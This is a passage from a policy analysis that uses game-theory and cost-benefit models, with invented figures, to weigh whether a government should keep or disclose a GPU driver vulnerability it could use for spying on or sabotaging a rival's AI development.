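| Delay the whole project | Weeks for one run, longer if chips or power run short | Blocking chip supplies, or interfering with the power supply | Secrecy, and less risk of open conflict |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists poisoned data, power cuts and interference with chip manufacturing among possible methods of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. That would cause a much longer delay than spoiling a training run, but a government could hardly do it in secret.

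N-days, flaws for which the vendor has already released a fix, may be the most useful substitute because the agency can use them without withholding a fix from developers at home. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that found 35 per cent of Linux flaws still unpatched a month after release, and note that Chinese military spies kept getting into foreign networks whose owners had not fixed known flaws. If the rival is as slow to patch, an agency that works quickly could use one of the 98 display driver flaws NVIDIA disclosed in September.

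If security at most AI laboratories is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, an attacker would gain little by using the driver flaw against them. The flaw would be more useful against a well-protected rival, but that rival would also be more likely to detect the exploit and copy it.

### Doubts about using it

A flaw kept for sabotage has no direct effect unless leaders are willing to use it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader deciding whether to sabotage an American AI project would have to consider that risk. An American president would have to consider how China might respond, and neither leader could be confident that the sabotage would work.

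Leaders would also have trouble deciding when to use the flaw. AI development has no clear trigger like a missile launch. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all expect a rival to advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, so leaders might hold the flaw until it was too late to use.

Researchers at RAND have proposed strategies that would make less use of such a flaw. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress. Under either strategy, the driver flaw would still be useful for spying but less useful for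 sabotage, and the case for getting it fixed at home would be stronger.

### Stockpiling as a game

Two states can each have good reasons to keep a flaw even though both would be better off if both disclosed it. In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) showed this with a simple game. Two states run the same software, and each decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw if it finds one. A state that finds the flaw does not know whether the other found it first. Disclosure leads to an immediate fix that protects both.

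Being the only holder is worth 1, and being the state without the flaw costs 1. If neither discloses, each also loses δ, the harm from criminals and others who exploit the unfixed flaw. The first state's skill, *k*, is its chance of finding the flaw before the other does. It is also its chance of finding a flaw that the other already holds. The second state has the corresponding chance, 1 − *k*. If both keep what they find, the first state can expect

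*k*²(1 − δ) − (1 − *k*)²(1 + δ) − 2*k*(1 − *k*)δ.

The first term covers cases where only the first state has the flaw, the second covers cases where only its rival has it, and the third covers cases where both have it. With equal skill (*k* = 0.5) and δ = 0.2, the first state's results are as follows.

| | The rival would keep it | The rival would disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| The first state would keep it | −0.2 | 0.2 |
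| The first state would disclose it | −0.3 | 0 |

Each state does better by keeping the flaw, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep it and end up with −0.2, although they could both have had 0.

For equally skilled states, this result holds until δ reaches one third. Above that, one state discloses while the other keeps. If one state is less skilled, it starts disclosing at a lower δ. At *k* = 0.6, the weaker state would start disclosing at δ = 0.25, and the stronger at 0.43. Both states always disclosing is stable only if δ reaches 1, because a state that knows its rival will report everything can safely keep what it finds. At worst, the rival gets the flaw fixed.

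Moore and colleagues then added a separate rate for rediscovery, *r*. For equally skilled states, their equations imply that both keep flaws as long as δ is below (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). This limit is 0.82 at *r* = 0.1, which they considered realistic for Windows flaws in 2010, and falls to 0.25 at *r* = 0.6, so frequent rediscovery makes disclosure attractive at a much lower level of harm.

In a second version of the game, the states attack with the flaws they keep, and if both have the same flaw, whoever strikes first wins. Equally skilled states both choose to attack unless one of them would strike first less than a quarter of the time. A cautious government therefore has more reason to disclose a flaw, because its rival would probably use a shared one first.

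The game fits the GPU driver well in one respect, because both sides run the driver and a public fix protects both. The assumption that both sides' losses are equal fits less well. If the leading side's models are worth more, a flaw that both states hold harms the leader more than it helps. Suppose δ is zero, the states are equally skilled, and the rival keeps what it finds. At *r* = 0.1, the leader should still keep the flaw unless its loss from being exposed to the rival is more than 5.5 times its gain from holding the flaw. At *r* = 0.6, the threshold falls to about 1.3, so even a modest lead could be enough reason to disclose.

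Moore and colleagues also acknowledge the simplifying assumptions that there are only two states, every attack succeeds, and nobody retaliates. These assumptions make keeping a flaw look better than it would be if sabotage could fail or start a wider conflict.

### When to use a flaw

Axelrod and Iliev leave out the home side's exposure and ask when the holder of a flaw should use it. They describe the flaw by two probabilities. Its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder leaves it alone. Its stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. The stakes vary from year to year, and the holder knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones.

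The holder chooses a threshold and uses the flaw whenever the stakes reach it. If *h* is the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the weight given to next year's gains compared with this year's, the flaw's expected lifetime value is

*hG* / [1 − *wP* + *hw*(*P* − *S*)].

A low threshold for using the flaw means using it more often but gaining less each time. It also raises the chance of losing the flaw before something important happens.

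Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the stakes with the roll of a six-sided die. They set *w* at 0.9 and assume that using a flaw halves its chance of survival. They also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the most important events in international affairs matter far more than ordinary ones. The table applies their formula to two flaws, one with a 5.7 per cent chance of being lost in a year if unused and the other with a 60 per cent chance.

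| Chance of losing an unused flaw in a year | Stakes from 1 to 6 | Stakes from 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Use it at 3 or more | Use it at 16 or more |
| 60% | Use it at once, whatever the stakes | Use it at 4 or more |

If AI tools make rediscovery much more common, states that hold flaws will probably use them sooner and for smaller stakes. Axelrod and Iliev predicted the same effect from the growing market in zero-days. A rival on the verge of superintelligence would correspond to a stake of 32, but an agency might have used up its driver flaw on routine spying long before then.

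An exploit that needs several flaws is even less durable. Axelrod and Iliev thought that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, and that this put pressure on its owners to use it early. If four flaws each have a 94.3 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all four last is 79 per cent. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the combined chance is under 3 per cent.

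For domestic developers, the most troubling flaw is one with high persistence and low stealth, because its owner does best by saving it for a crisis. Until then, the flaw could stay open for years without producing any benefit. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders not to judge the danger they face by the attacks they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be saving its best methods. The lack of known attacks on AI clusters through secret driver flaws is therefore weak evidence that rivals hold no such flaws.

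A commentary on a University of Kent blog objected that the model requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things nobody can measure, including the effect of an attack. Paulson and Griffin offered a rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, partly because so many quantities in Axelrod and Iliev's were hard to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev's model also assumes that the holder knows the current stakes, but if a rival's AI advances in small steps, an agency may not recognise when the stakes reach 32.

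### When to disclose a flaw

Economists have also modelled the American process as a choice of date, with immediate disclosure as one possible answer. A kept flaw produces a stream of benefits, *b*(*t*), and a stream of expected costs, *c*(*t*). If the government discloses it at time *T*, the net value of having kept it is

∫₀ᵀ [*b*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] d*t*.

The best date to disclose a flaw is normally the point at which another month of secrecy would do as much harm as good. If the harm is greater from the start and stays greater, the government should disclose at once. The best date is later if the flaw yields more valuable intelligence or if the government can reliably detect others using it, and earlier if others are more likely to discover it.

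Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver flaw at first yields intelligence worth $10 million a month, and that this value falls by $0.5 million each month as the rival moves work to Huawei's chips. The expected cost starts at $2 million a month and rises by $0.5 million each month. Value and cost are equal after eight months, by which time the flaw has produced a net gain of $32 million.

Now suppose a new AI model, released at the end of the third month, doubles the expected cost from then on. The best date becomes earlier, at the end of the fourth month, and the net gain falls to about $20 million. If the board waited for its annual review, the gain would become a loss of about $28 million. An agency could use its estimate of the best date as a deadline for the next review, even if the exact figures are uncertain.

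Nobody outside government has the data to fill in such a model, but it helps explain how a decision may have gone wrong. The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years. Officials may have valued the intelligence so highly that they accepted the danger, or they may have left out the possibility of a leak. They may also have overestimated how quickly Windows users would install a fix. Either of the last two mistakes would have made the best disclosure date look later than it was.

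The model can also incorporate the charter's preference for disclosure. Officials could discount uncertain future benefits more heavily than uncertain future costs, which would make the disclosure date earlier. How much to discount them would still be a policy decision.

### A break-even test

An article in Lawfare describes the American and British criteria as a balance between offensive and defensive interests. A simple test makes that balance explicit for one year. The agency should keep the flaw if

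(1 − *a*)*V* > *p* × *e* × *L*.

*V* is the flaw's operational value over the year, and *a* is the share of that value the agency could get by other means. The exposure depends on *p*, the chance that a hostile party gets the flaw; *e*, the share of the home side's developers still exposed to it; and *L*, those developers' expected loss if a hostile party has the flaw and all of them are exposed.

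The table sets *L* at $1 billion, from the earlier example of a $10 billion model and a 10 per cent chance of theft, rather than at the full value of the best model. All the table's inputs are illustrative, including RAND's 5.7 per cent, which counts only flaws that became public.

| *p* | *e* | *a* | *V* must exceed | If *L* is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 100% | 0 | 5.7% of *L* | $57 million |
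| 60% | 100% | 0 | 60% of *L* | $600 million |
| 60% | 30% | 0 | 18% of *L* | $180 million |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 36% of *L* | $360 million |

Suppose a year of spying through the flaw is worth $100 million and the agency has no other way to get the information. The agency should then keep the flaw in the first case and disclose it in the others. If every developer is exposed, it should disclose the flaw once *p* passes 10 per cent. If it could quietly protect 70 per cent of them, that limit would rise to 33 per cent.

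A flaw kept only for sabotage is harder to justify. Suppose a successful attack would be worth $2 billion, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that an occasion for it will arise during the year. If leaders would approve the attack half the time and it would succeed 40 per cent of the time, *V* is $2 billion × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or $40 million. That is too little to justify keeping the flaw, even in the first case.

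The test reduces *V* to account for the agency's other ways in, but it doesn't reduce *L* in the same way. A hostile service has other ways in too, so *L* should include only the additional damage that the flaw makes possible. An agency that ignored this would disclose too readily when laboratories at home were badly protected.

Developers remain exposed after disclosure until they install the fix, so the agency should subtract the loss expected during that time from its estimate of the loss that disclosure would prevent.

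### Costs outside the test

The test also leaves out the harm, including harm to the vendor, that would follow if the public learned what the agency had done. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers released exploits for firewalls made by the American companies Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that under the government's own policy the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" the flaws to those companies.

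NVIDIA shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026. At that rate, and at an invented average price of $10,000, its yearly sales there would be about $13.6 billion. If there was a 5 per cent chance of the secret getting out, and NVIDIA would then lose a tenth of those sales, the expected loss would be $68 million. Adding that to the $57 million in the first row of the table raises the break-even value to $125 million, so an agency that expected $100 million worth of intelligence should now disclose the flaw. Lost revenue overstates the harm to the country, though, because NVIDIA might sell some of the chips elsewhere.

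Customers who discover that a supplier's country has power over them may also leave for good. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China, which cut off exports of rare-earth minerals in September 2010 during a dispute with Japan. Japan released a detained fishing captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and other countries then invested in production outside China, so that China could not use the same threat again. If an attack through NVIDIA's driver became known, Chinese customers could leave in the same way.

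Diplomatic harm is harder to measure in dollars. Stuxnet became public because its code escaped from its target, and Axelrod and Iliev count the broken precedent against industrial sabotage as one of its harms. Soon afterwards, Iran launched cyberattacks, including one that reached 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Axelrod and Iliev also credit the escape with alerting the operators of critical infrastructure to a real danger. In the GPU driver case, allied governments whose developers had been exposed would have a separate grievance.

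The review board may not give these harms enough weight. For *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, Polley (2022) interviewed specialists and others with a stake in the American review process. They thought it gave more attention to the government's interests than to those of consumers and industry. Polley recommended expanding the charter's criteria on industry and international relations. Her evidence is limited to perceptions of the process because outsiders cannot examine the decisions.

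One omitted factor favours keeping the flaw. A public fix also protects the rival's cluster from both the agency and other countries' spies. Moore and colleagues considered two ways to avoid helping an adversary in this way, export controls on ordinary software and secret patching arranged with the government, but thought either would make adversaries suspicious.

The agency should count only the rival's protection from others as an additional gain, because *V* already includes the access that the agency itself would lose. Some of that protection may even be welcome, since people in the United States are also safer if the fix keeps criminals from stealing a powerful Chinese model. But if the rival's better security put the United States at a disadvantage worth $30 million, keeping the flaw would be worth $130 million, which is $5 million more than the $125 million cost. No agency could estimate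 these figures closely enough to rely on that difference.
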